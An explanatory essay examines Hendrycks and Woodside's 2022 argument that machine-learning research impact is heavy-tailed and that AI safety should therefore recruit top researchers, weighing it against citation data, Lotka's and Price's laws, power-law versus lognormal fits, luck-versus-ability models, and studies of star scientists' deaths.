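# Heavy-tailed research impact and the case for recruiting top machine-learning researchers to AI safety

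## What Hendrycks and Woodside argued in 2022

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Their field is much smaller than machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly all advanced AI now comes from machine learning. People who want AI safety to grow try to bring researchers, money and institutions into it, which they call field-building. They cannot approach everyone, and whom they should approach depends a good deal on how evenly influence is spread across researchers.

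In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that research impact in machine learning is distributed very unevenly, and that the safety field therefore needs more support among the few researchers at the top. Hendrycks was then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and Woodside was a Yale undergraduate on leave to work with him. Hendrycks has since become director of the Center for AI Safety, according to the author's note in his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

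Hendrycks and Woodside made the argument in a series of online posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. The series proposed a way of doing safety research that the wider machine-learning community could adopt alongside existing approaches. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to copy habits that had worked in machine learning, such as setting measurable goals and running repeated experiments, and to avoid capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. They also wanted more attention paid to incentives, laboratory culture, and who holds important positions. Their case for recruiting top researchers belongs to this social side of the problem.

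### Heavy tails and the Matthew effect

In a heavy-tailed distribution, which Hendrycks and Woodside call "long-tailed", a few very large values make up much of the total. Human height has no such tail. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compared the tallest adult man on record, at 272 cm, with the shortest, at 57 cm, and got a ratio of 4.8. The same comparison for American towns gave a ratio of at least 150,000, since New York had 8 million people in the 2000 census and Duffield, Virginia, had 52. Heights follow a bell curve, so the average tells you roughly how tall any one man will be. The average population of American towns tells you little about the size of any one town, because a few very large cities pull it up.

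Two heavy-tailed distributions matter for research. In a power law, frequency falls as a fixed power of size, so if the power is 2, things twice as large are a quarter as common. In a lognormal, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. At the largest sizes, frequency falls more slowly in a power law than in a lognormal.

In the 2022 series, the rare extremes are people and papers. Hendrycks later applied the same idea to disasters. According to *Tail Events and Black Swans*, on the AI Safety Book companion site to his textbook, rare extremes can account for most of the expected harm when a distribution has a long tail.

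The Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, is the tendency of early success, deserved or lucky, to bring resources and attention that produce more success. Hendrycks and Woodside traced how it works in a research career. A doctoral student publishes a paper that does well, perhaps by chance. The paper helps the student get a better adviser, a fellowship and more computing power, and then a job at a leading institution. There, the researcher attracts stronger students and larger grants, gives more invited talks, and finds more readers for every new paper, even if the work has stopped being useful. Two equally talented students can end up with very different records because one of them had an early success.

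### The argument in five premises

Hendrycks and Woodside spread the argument over the second and third posts and did not number its steps. Put in order, the premises are these:

1. Research impact is very unequal. This comes from the second post, which reports that the top 1% of lead authors at major conferences received 35.5% of the citations to those authors' papers.
2. The inequality largely reflects ability. This is also in the second post. Hendrycks and Woodside allowed that luck plays a part, but they pointed to a correlation of 0.55 between researchers' earlier and later citations.
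3. People who have already had extreme impact will produce most of the impact to come. The second post draws this from the first two premises, and advises readers to pay most attention to such people.
4. A very small number of people will set the research directions for the most advanced AI systems. This comes from the third post. Experiments on those systems cost so much that few people will be in a position to decide on them.
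5. Most top researchers are unsympathetic to safety. The third post states this flatly, and the second gives the background.

In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that the safety field win over more of the existing top researchers, including those in China, and train safety-minded people to become top researchers.

Hendrycks and Woodside based their case on their own analysis of citations, not on Price's law, the hypothesis that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. Under Price's law, ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors. Hendrycks and Woodside also found that differences in the number of papers people wrote were far too small to explain the differences in how often others cited them. Their first premise therefore does not depend on Price's law holding in machine learning.

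The case for recruiting top researchers can rest on output or on control. The argument from output is that if a few people do most of the work that matters, a safety field without them will get little done. The argument from control is that if a few people will decide how to build and test the most powerful systems, their views on risk matter a great deal. The second post contains material for the argument from output, but Hendrycks and Woodside used it there as a guide to judging researchers' track records and did not call for recruiting anyone. They made that call in the third post, where they argued from control. Recruiting a famous laboratory head who never writes a safety paper but gives the safety team its share of the computers would count as a success under the argument from control, but not under the argument from output.

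The two parts of the recommendation also work on different timescales. Persuading someone who already runs a large laboratory could change decisions within months, while training a student to the same level takes many years, and most students will not reach it. Hendrycks and Woodside still saw a reason for patience, which was that researchers last longer than techniques. They observed that machine learning goes through upheavals in which new methods replace old ones, and almost no technique that a safety researcher could have devised in the late 2000s would still be in use. Had more researchers cared about safety in 2009, they wrote, many more professors would have been working on it by 2022 and recruiting students of their own.

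Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that they had little evidence for their claim about researchers being unsympathetic to safety. Nobody had surveyed experts about safety for some time, so they relied mainly on Hendrycks's impressions. He also went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, and judged about 2% of them to be related to safety; he and Woodside thought the share for machine learning as a whole should be above 30%. That count measures what researchers worked on, and someone can be sympathetic to safety while working on something else. They gave several reasons for the lack of sympathy. Many researchers believed that technology would do enormous good and wanted to be part of it. Earlier waves of overpromising had made talk of human-level AI disreputable. Safety advocates had also complained a great deal while contributing few papers that machine-learning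 researchers admired. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that an earlier paper on safety problems, which Hendrycks wrote with three other researchers for an academic audience, did not fully discuss existential risk because much of that audience would not have been receptive.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal likewise recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as "very fringe". In the same article Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. But the article also reports that safety research has been gaining ground as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream. The premise therefore describes 2022, and as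 it weakens, there is less to gain from persuading the top researchers who remain unconvinced.

To persuade top researchers to work on safety, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended giving them interesting, well-defined problems that they could start on immediately, supported by funding, prizes and workshops. They thought that neither money nor warnings would persuade these researchers. They also advised anyone who wanted to be heard to contribute before complaining.

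### Why a few researchers pull so far ahead

In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside described three processes that generate very large impact: factors that multiply one another, preferential attachment, and work at what they called the edge of chaos.

The multiplying factors do most of the explaining. Hendrycks and Woodside listed eight things that a researcher's impact depends on: time, drive, computing hardware, collaborators, how efficient those collaborators are, taste in problems, cognitive ability, and a supply of creative ideas. Suppose that each contributes separately, so that the total is a sum. A researcher who is 1.5 times better than average on all eight then comes out 1.5 times better overall. Now suppose that each factor scales the effect of the others, so that the total is a product. The same researcher comes out at

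1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6,

or about 26 times better than average. A researcher at three quarters of the average on every factor gets 0.75⁸, about a tenth. Nobody in the example is extraordinary at anything, and yet one person achieves 256 times as much as the other.

Heavy tails follow from this because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. If the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve, impact is lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. The second post's closing summary, however, calls research impact "power-law distributed", a stronger claim than multiplication alone would justify. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on processes with many steps, points out that people often propose power laws without checking whether a lognormal fits the data better. For recruiters,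 the difference mostly affects how much the best ten people matter compared with the next thousand.

The multiplicative idea is older than machine learning. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, published a version of it in 1957 after gathering statistics on the papers and patents of researchers at several laboratories. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight hurdles that he thought a scientist must clear to get a paper out:

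- thinking of a good problem
- being able to work on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper
- persisting with the changes a journal asks for

If a scientist clears each hurdle with some probability, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities. Shockley concluded from this that a manager who wants the most output per dollar should hire from the far end of the tail, because the best researchers produce at least ten times as much as the average researcher for perhaps 50% to 100% more salary. He made this case, which is close to the argument from output, 65 years before Hendrycks and Woodside.

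When factors multiply, one very low factor can also offset strengths in all the others. Someone 1.5 times better than average on seven factors, but with a twentieth of the usual computing power, ends up at 1.5⁷ × 0.05, or about 0.85 of the average. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore warned against picking people for a single quality such as intelligence or mathematical skill. A team of only International Mathematical Olympiad medallists might do less than a mixed team whose members make up for one another's weaknesses. They wrote that taste, drive and creativity also have to count, and that these take years to show.

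Shockley's hurdles are all more or less matters of personal skill or character, but half of the factors that Hendrycks and Woodside listed (time, hardware, collaborators and the efficiency of collaborators) depend heavily on where a person works and who pays. In their model, if two researchers have the same drive, taste, intellect and creativity, but one has twice as much of each of the other four factors, that researcher will have 2⁴, or 16, times the impact. The model therefore explains why impact is unequal without showing that ability is the reason, so it supports the second premise less than it might seem to.

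Preferential attachment is a process in which whatever is already large grows fastest. In careers, it is called the Matthew effect. Several readers of the post on Shockley offered the Matthew effect as an alternative to his explanation of lopsided research output. Hendrycks and Woodside treated the two as working together, and concluded that researchers gain a lot from doing very well early in their careers.

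Hendrycks and Woodside used the idea of the "edge of chaos" to discuss which problems to choose. Some areas are too disordered for anyone to make progress, and others are so orderly that the easy discoveries have already been made. They argued that the large returns lie between the two, where a researcher can turn some of the confusion into something others can work on. Their main example was designing a good measure of progress for a vague problem. A researcher's impact in these areas depends partly on timing, and the right moment can't be recreated at will.

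### What the authors' own cautions do to the recommendation

Hendrycks and Woodside told readers to correct for the Matthew effect before judging anyone's ability. They imagined a researcher whose badly flawed paper starts a trend. For a couple of years the researcher gains collaborators and co-authors many well-cited papers, then becomes a manager at a company laboratory and keeps publishing with the help of a large staff and plenty of computing power. This person would be eminent but might not be exceptionally talented at research. They wrote that a full evaluation of ability must divide a researcher's achievements by the resources behind them.

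Correcting for the help a scientist has had is hard, because nobody publishes a figure for it and some of it results from ability, since good students seek out good advisers. Even a rough correction would remove some of the most cited scientists from a list of the most able and add some obscure ones who did a lot with little help. This damages the argument from output but has almost no effect on the argument from control, because the imaginary manager can do the same things with his budget and staff however he got them.

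In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside also cautioned the field to diversify. They accepted that a few grants will produce nearly all the benefit of any set of grants, but denied that anyone can reliably pick those few in advance, because the tails "cannot be fully known beforehand". They recommended backing many projects that each have a fair chance of very large success. An individual might still do best to specialise, but the field as a whole should not put all its resources into one favourite. They were writing about grants and lines of research, but the same reasoning applies to people.

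The worse recruiters are at predicting who will become a top researcher, the more newcomers they need to back to have a good chance of including one. Suppose, for illustration, that one newcomer in a hundred will become a top researcher and that recruiters cannot tell which. Backing ten newcomers gives a 10% chance of including at least one top researcher, and backing a hundred gives 63%. If recruiters learn to choose well enough to triple the odds for each person, backing thirty gives 60%.

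A commenter on the third post objected to Hendrycks and Woodside's comparison with finance. The commenter argued that investors diversify because they will accept a lower expected return to make their returns less variable, whereas a field trying to prevent a catastrophe should do whatever reduces the risk most. The objection is sound as a criticism of the comparison. If a hundred grants to one person did a hundred times as much good as one grant, spreading them among equally promising people would gain nothing on average. The case for breadth therefore has to rest on diminishing returns and on what the field learns by trying several things, which the commenter also valued.

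The caution applies mostly to the part of the recommendation about training. Established researchers have records to examine, though the Matthew effect has inflated them. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that selecting doctoral students is "very noisy" because students have almost no record. A programme to train the next generation of top researchers has to select people before the best evidence exists, so by Hendrycks and Woodside's own reasoning it must take in many who will never get near the top.

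## What counts of papers and citations show

The claim that research impact is very unequal rests mainly on citation counts from Hendrycks and Woodside's second post. They took everyone who was first author of at least one paper at a leading machine-learning conference between 2016 and 2020, and added up the citations to each person's first-author papers from those years. They treated the first author as the person who led the research. They used Semantic Scholar, a public database of research papers, and warned that their figures were only as accurate as its records.

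Among 26,381 researchers, the top 1% (about 264 people) received 35.5% of the citations, and the top 0.1% (about 26 people) received 13.6%. The most cited person, the computer-vision researcher Kaiming He, received 3.5%, which is about 920 times the average (0.035 × 26,381).

Citations were distributed even more unequally among papers than among people. Of 5,155 papers from 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. The paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks, alone received 11.6%. Without it, the share of the top 1% would drop to about 46%. Hendrycks and Woodside found a similar skew within CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, so differences between conferences do not explain the skew.

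Some of the gap between researchers reflects when they published, because by 2022 a paper from 2016 had been out for about six years and a paper from 2020 for only about two. Counting only first authors also leaves out supervisors, who are usually listed last. Many of the laboratory heads whom Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to persuade are supervisors, so the figures are a poor guide to who those people are.

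Hendrycks and Woodside also wrote that machine learning has "~1,000x researchers", by analogy with the "10x engineers" of the software industry. Their measure was "highly influential citations", a Semantic Scholar count that leaves out passing mentions and includes citations where, for example, the later paper refers to the work several times or uses its method. Kaiming He had about 30,000 of these and a typical published doctoral student had about one, which is a ratio of about 30,000 rather than 1,000. The thousandfold figure is nearer to the gap they described among graduates of top doctoral programmes, some of whom finish with 1,000 highly influential citations and others with a handful. Such ratios depend heavily on the lower count. If the typical student gained a second citation, the ratio of 30,000 would halve.

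### Newer measurements

In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 60,406 papers published at seven AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. The coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8 across the conferences. At most conferences, citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021 and then became more concentrated again. At ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, the average paper had 230 citations and the median paper had 35. About 2.9% of ICLR papers had at least 1,000 citations, compared with 1.5% at NeurIPS and 0.2% at IJCAI, a broader AI conference.

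These figures confirm that citations are very unequal, but perhaps less so than in the 2016 sample. If citations within a conference followed a lognormal, Gini coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8 would correspond to top-1% shares of about 13% and 30%, well below 52.7%. The lognormal may understate the effect of a few papers as successful as Adam, or citations may have been unusually unequal in 2016. Ma and colleagues did not add up citations by author, so their work updates only the figures for papers.

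The larger studies of individual scientists cover science as a whole. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises one by Nielsen and Andersen, who analysed 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The share of citations going to the most cited 1% of scientists rose from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. But these scientists' productivity did not rise if credit for each paper is divided among its authors, and neither did their impact per paper.

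Larger teams may explain part of the increase, as Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reported. Suppose a scientist who used to write one paper a year alone now co-writes ten a year, each with ten authors. The scientist's output is still one paper a year if credit is divided among the authors, but if each author gets full credit, it grows tenfold and the scientist's citation count also rises.

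The same problem affects a figure from Ioannidis and colleagues, which *Young Male and Female Scientists* also reports. Fewer than 1% of 15.2 million scientists published in every year from 1996 to 2011, but that group wrote or co-wrote 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. A paper with twenty authors counts towards the 87.1% even if only one of them belongs to the group.

By contrast, *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) reports that citations in the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences spread over a growing proportion of papers during the twentieth century, although a minority of papers still received most of them. Citations can spread across more papers while becoming concentrated among fewer people, if those people put their names to more of the papers.

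### Lotka's law and Price's law

People often support claims about star researchers with two older regularities, both of which concern how many papers people write, not how often those papers are cited. Alfred Lotka published one of them in 1926. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) recounts that he counted the names in a ten-year index of chemistry papers, crediting only the senior author of each joint paper. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². Under this rule, about 61% of authors have one paper, 15% have two and 7% have three. Lotka left the most prolific authors out of his fit, so his evidence is weakest for the star researchers these claims are about.

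Derek de Solla Price proposed the square-root rule, now called Price's law, in 1963. It follows from Lotka's law only under an extra condition, though *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) presents it simply as a consequence of that law. *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka* (Egghe, 1987) works out how the share of the top authors depends on the average number of papers per author.

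An example shows what the condition amounts to. Take a field of 10,000 authors that follows Lotka's law. About *C*/*n*² authors have *n* papers each, where *C* is the number of authors with one paper, here about 6,100. Together, the authors with *n* papers write *n* × *C*/*n*² = *C*/*n* papers. If the most prolific author has *m* papers, the total is

*C* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*),

and half of it comes from authors with more than about 0.75 × √*m* papers.

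If Lotka's law holds even for the most prolific author, that person has written about 6,000 papers. Half of all papers then come from the roughly 100 authors with more than about 58 each, which matches Price's law. But hardly anyone writes 6,000 papers. If no one writes more than 200, half of all papers come from the roughly 540 authors with more than about ten each, and the top 100 write only about a quarter.

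Real data are even further from Price's law. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, gave the law an exact mathematical form and found no empirical support for it. In Lotka's chemistry data, the most prolific authors, equal in number to the square root of the total, wrote less than 20% of the papers. In the 50 data sets that Nicholls compiled in 1988, the top group also wrote well under half of the papers. In some of those data sets, people with a single paper wrote more than half.

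Nicholls found that Lotka's law fit better, though with a larger exponent of about 2.5 in the sciences and humanities and about 3 in the social sciences. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reports an exponent of 2.84 for artificial intelligence. With that exponent, 81% of authors write only one paper, and together they write about 55% of all papers.

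The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out a logical problem with Price's law. Suppose that ten fields have 100 authors each and the same pattern of output. Under the law, ten people in each field write half its papers, which makes 100 people in all. But if the ten fields are treated as one field of 1,000 authors, the law implies that about 32 people wrote half of the same papers.

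People who repeat Hendrycks and Woodside's conclusion may have Price's law in mind. Price's law is about papers, but if it held by analogy for citations, the top 162 or so of the 26,381 researchers (the square root) would have received half of the citations. The top 264 received 35.5%, so the top 162 must have received less than that, probably around 29%. That is still a very high concentration for about 0.6% of the researchers.

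### Power law or lognormal?

A power law and a lognormal can look almost the same. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal bends downwards. Over a short stretch, the bend is slight and easy to mistake for a straight line. It becomes obvious only at the far end, where there are very few people or papers to plot. Researchers also usually fit power laws only to data above some threshold, which leaves a small part of the data and an even shorter stretch of the curve.

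Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, used statistical tests to check whether citations to the most cited articles follow a power law, drawing on 2.2 million journal articles in 27 broad fields. He ruled out a power law in 13 fields, including computer science. In the other 14, he usually could not distinguish it from most of the alternative distributions. Where a power law did fit, it generally covered less than 1% of the articles. Brzezinski left out conference papers, the main form of publication in machine learning, so his result for computer science is only indirect evidence about the field that Hendrycks and Woodside studied.

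Their own figures show how hard the choice is. The table compares these figures with three curves, each adjusted to give the top 1% the same 35.5% share.

| | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Woodside's count | 35.5% | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Lognormal | 35.5% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Power law for all researchers | 35.5% | 21% | 10% |
| Power law for the top 1% only, also matched to the top 0.1% | 35.5% | 13.6% | 3.5% |

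A power law that covers everyone greatly overestimates citations at the very top. The lognormal comes close, and a power law that begins at the top 1% comes closer, but that power law matches two of the three figures by construction. The choice between these two depends largely on one person's citation count.

The difference between the power law and the lognormal grows beyond the range of the data. In a field ten times as large, the power law for the top 1% would put the leading researcher at about 3,500 times the average, and the lognormal would put them at about 1,500 times. Justifying a large recruitment budget by the value of a researcher more exceptional than any yet seen therefore means relying on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

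In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours therefore suggests setting aside the choice of curve and asking what share of the total comes from the top 1% or 10%. Anyone can read that share directly from the data.

### How research compares with other work

Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, the longer review behind that article, gives such shares for many kinds of work. In it, the share of the top 1% ranges from 3% to over 80%.

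| Measure | Population | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | Applicants for such jobs | 3.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | Applicants for such jobs | 3.7% |
| Papers written | Scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations received | Scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least six weeks on it | 46% |
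| Founders' equity | Companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | Over 80% |

The number of papers that scientists write has a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, unlike the output of cooks, but the top 1% produce almost the same share of the total in both groups. A recruiter therefore learns very little from the term "heavy-tailed" without a figure for how heavy the tail is.

The 7.2% for scientists' citations is also far below the 35.5% for machine learning. The two figures describe different populations, and Daniel and Todd warn against comparing such figures directly. The 7.2% comes from a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to 2,887 physicists, each with at least ten papers and a publishing career of at least 20 years. That group excludes people who publish once and leave research, but Hendrycks and Woodside included them. Recruiters choosing among established researchers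 may therefore face much smaller differences than they would expect from the 35.5%.

Even the way a study handles a citation cut-off can change its result. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) compares universities using only scientists with at least 500 citations, and subtracts 500 from each scientist's total. Two scientists with 600 and 1,500 citations are therefore counted as having 100 and 1,000, which raises the ratio between them from 2.5 to 1 to 10 to 1.

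### What citations leave out

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that citations can credit the wrong people. Their example was TensorFlow, a widely used software library for machine learning, whose paper has several dozen authors. Any of them can look influential because of that paper alone. Counting only first authors avoids this, but gives the rest of the team no credit.

Citations also depend on how popular a topic is. Ma and colleagues found that citations to papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, peaked between 2017 and 2020 as new kinds of language model appeared. Citations slowed in 2021 and rose again after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers already working on language models gained readers each time without necessarily doing better work.

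Connections and location seem to matter too. *Beyond Content* (2025) examines 17,942 papers from three machine-learning conferences and reports that authors who are central in the co-author network receive more citations. Adding this information to content-based predictions reduced the error by only 2.4% to 4.8%, and well-connected authors may also write better papers in ways that the content measures miss. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compares citations with the similarity of abstracts across nearly 20 million papers and finds a growing citation gap between leading countries and others doing similar research. A recruiter who relies on citation counts will tend to overlook researchers outside the leading countries.

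Even a perfect measure of influence would not measure value, as Hendrycks and Woodside also accepted. Adam made neural networks easier to train, which helps people who build more capable systems at least as much as people who try to make them safe. Someone can lead the citation rankings through capabilities research alone. Citations also don't measure mentoring, good talks or anything a company decides not to publish. That last gap is serious for the argument from control, because someone can direct a company's most advanced experiments without publishing.

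A commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a researcher who gets 1,000 times the citations. The commenter doubted that the funder should, because the next-best researcher's work is probably not much worse, and the best researcher may even use that work.

Hendrycks and Woodside defended the use of citations because they knew of no better measure of influence that could cover thousands of people who do not know one another. They gave evidence that expert judgement, the obvious alternative, is unreliable. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same 10% of submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from random decisions. At ICLR in 2020, reviewers' scores were only very weakly related to later citations once the analysis controlled for acceptance.

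Machine-learning researchers still rely on citations, which *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) calls the field's "primary proxy for research impact". Hendrycks and Woodside added that this reliance had not stopped the field from being very good at advancing capabilities. That is a reasonable defence of using citations to identify who advances capabilities, but a weaker one for identifying who would do good safety research, because the 2022 counts did not separate safety papers from the rest.

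## Whether the gaps reflect ability and can be predicted

Citation counts record the impact researchers turned out to have, but a recruiter has to act on the impact that can be predicted when choosing whom to approach. Observed impact can have a much heavier tail than predicted impact because it includes the effects of luck.

Daniel and Todd illustrate the difference with a lottery. Winnings are heavy-tailed, and the number of tickets people buy predicts how much they win. But if everyone buys between one and ten tickets, the best forecast for one player can't be more than ten times the forecast for another, however large the prize. Research could work the same way. If output were intelligence multiplied by heavy-tailed luck, and intelligence followed a bell curve, intelligence would predict output, but the predictions would also follow a bell curve.

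Finding a trait that correlates with success is therefore not enough to show that predicted impact is heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd wrote that common arguments for this are "often too quick", and their review left them slightly less confident that very heavy tails are widespread in predictions. They still concluded that predicted impact is heavy-tailed in science, where past citations predict later citations and prizes. Their best guess was that the same is true of other complex work.

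Agarwal and Gaulé found that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was associated with 4.5% more citations in later mathematical work. The link held among contestants from the same year who took doctorates at the same university. Over the full 42 points, that compounds to a little over a sixfold difference, which is substantial but far short of a thousandfold. The gap was larger for rare achievements. Olympiad gold medallists were about a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, as doctoral graduates of the ten best programmes.

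### How far an early record predicts a later one

Hendrycks and Woodside's main evidence against luck was that researchers whose earlier papers were highly cited tended to write highly cited papers later. They took researchers whose first lead-author paper at a major conference appeared in 2015, so that everyone had similar seniority. The logarithm of citations to each person's lead-author papers from 2016–17 had a correlation of 0.55 with the same figure for 2018–20. Pure luck would have given a correlation near zero.

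The square of 0.55 is about 0.30, so the earlier record explains about 30% of the variance in the later one. Suppose that one standard deviation is 0.7 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of five. This is an assumption for illustration. A researcher with 25 times the typical number of citations is then two standard deviations above average. The forecast for the later period is 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 standard deviations above average, which is a factor of

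10^(1.1 × 0.7) ≈ 5.9.

A 25-fold lead shrinks to about sixfold because of regression to the mean. People with extreme results have usually had some luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. Individuals also vary widely around the forecast. On the same assumption, nearly one in ten of these researchers would fall below the typical researcher in the later period.

How much a recruiter loses by relying on past records can be estimated from the same numbers. If citations follow a lognormal, the 1% of researchers who turn out to be most cited in the later period receive about 24% of that period's citations, while the 1% with the best earlier records receive about 7.5%. That is 7.5 times an equal share, but it falls far short of the third premise, that people who have already had extreme impact will produce most of the future impact. Both figures would be higher if citations were more widely spread,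 and a record longer than two years should predict better.

The correlation also doesn't show why some people stayed ahead. A researcher who had a famous adviser, a popular topic and plenty of computing power in 2016 probably still had most of these advantages in 2018. They would put that researcher ahead of an equally able one in both periods, producing a correlation without any difference in ability. Like the Matthew effect, this is a problem mainly for the argument from output, since a recruit who changes jobs may leave the advantages behind.

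### Luck and stability over a career

Ben's *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact* reproduces an exchange in which Jan Kulveit described the extreme case, where luck explains everything. In his analogy, prospectors wander at random among gold deposits of very unequal size. A few get very rich, but looking for the next great prospector would be pointless. Ben replied that people such as the physicist Richard Feynman had several major insights in succession, which random wandering would rarely produce.

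Kulveit thought that the truth lay somewhere between, and found support in the 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues, who drew on more than 450,000 physics papers to model long careers. As Daniel and Todd explain, their model treats the citations to a paper after ten years as *Q* × *p*. *Q* is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. *p* is luck, which each paper draws afresh from a distribution that is the same for everyone. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating the personal factor:

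*Q* = exp(average log citations of the scientist's papers − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of log *p*. If one scientist's papers typically receive twice as many citations as another's, the first scientist has twice the *Q*.

Sinatra and colleagues found that the timing of a scientist's most cited paper looks random, with every paper from first to last equally likely to be the one. But they also found consistent differences between scientists, and a model that left these out did not fit the data. In Kulveit's prospecting analogy, the deposits are still random, but some prospectors are better at extracting the gold.

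Scientists differ moderately in *Q*. The 99th percentile is 2.9 times the median, and even the 99.99th is only 5.5 times the median. Luck varies more, with a 99th percentile 9.4 times the median, so one famous paper is weak evidence about its author's *Q*. Over many papers luck averages out, and total citations depend on *Q* and the number of papers. The 99th percentile for number of papers is 3.8 times the median, so a scientist at the 99th percentile on both would expect about 2.9 × 3.8 = 11 times the citations of a scientist at the median on both.

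Estimates of *Q* from early papers identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did, while the number of papers was barely better than chance. Forecasts for individuals were much less reliable. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict the h-index, the largest number *h* such that the scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. For about 40% of scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, the forecast was wrong by more than two standard deviations. The method also counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate from the first six years of a career isn't ready until year 16. Citations may build up faster in machine learning, but someone choosing doctoral students will have nothing to estimate *Q* from.

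Hot streaks complicate the *Q*-model. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes a model in which a person's impact rises for a limited period, and it reproduces the same differences between scientists as the *Q*-model. Daniel and Todd add that the streaks begin at random points and that a scientist's two most cited papers tend to fall closer together than they would by chance. A recruiter who hires someone because of recent successes may therefore be hiring them just before their streak ends.

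A stable *Q* may not reflect ability either. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* describes a model in which all papers are equally good. Each new paper cites three others at random and copies about a quarter of their references, so papers with many citations collect more. The model produces about 40 papers with at least 500 citations, close to the 44 found among 24,000 real papers. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) accepts that this simple version cannot explain why certain scientists keep writing highly cited papers, but argues that a modified copying model can. The Olympiad results are harder to explain by copying, because pupils earn their scores before they have any citations.

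Kulveit suggested that the less accurately someone can judge talent, the more widely they should spread their support. With 1,000 applicants, an excellent judge might support 20 of them individually. A good judge might do better by running workshops for 100, and someone who is much better than chance but not really good might do better by offering an online course to 400.

### When a star scientist dies

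A sudden death removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to how well the work is going, so it comes close to an experiment on what star scientists contribute. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Across 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor, they compared the coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. The coauthors' output, measured with more weight on papers in highly cited journals, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

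After a star died, output fell most, by 12.2%, among coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's. The loss was not significantly larger for coauthors at the same institution, former trainees, or coauthors of stars with connections to grant panels. This suggests that the coauthors lost a source of ideas more than a source of money or favours, though the study could not rule out a role for the stars' influence over journal editors. The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each, so a loss of 5% to 8% per coauthor adds up to the output of roughly two to four people. The deaths should not have had this effect if the stars had merely been lucky or good at collecting credit.

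In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the fields of 452 stars after they died. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which the dead scientists had worked with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Excluding the stars' own papers, publications by former collaborators fell by 20.7% and publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5.2%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

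Much of the new work came from people outside the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge a star who was still alive. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals.

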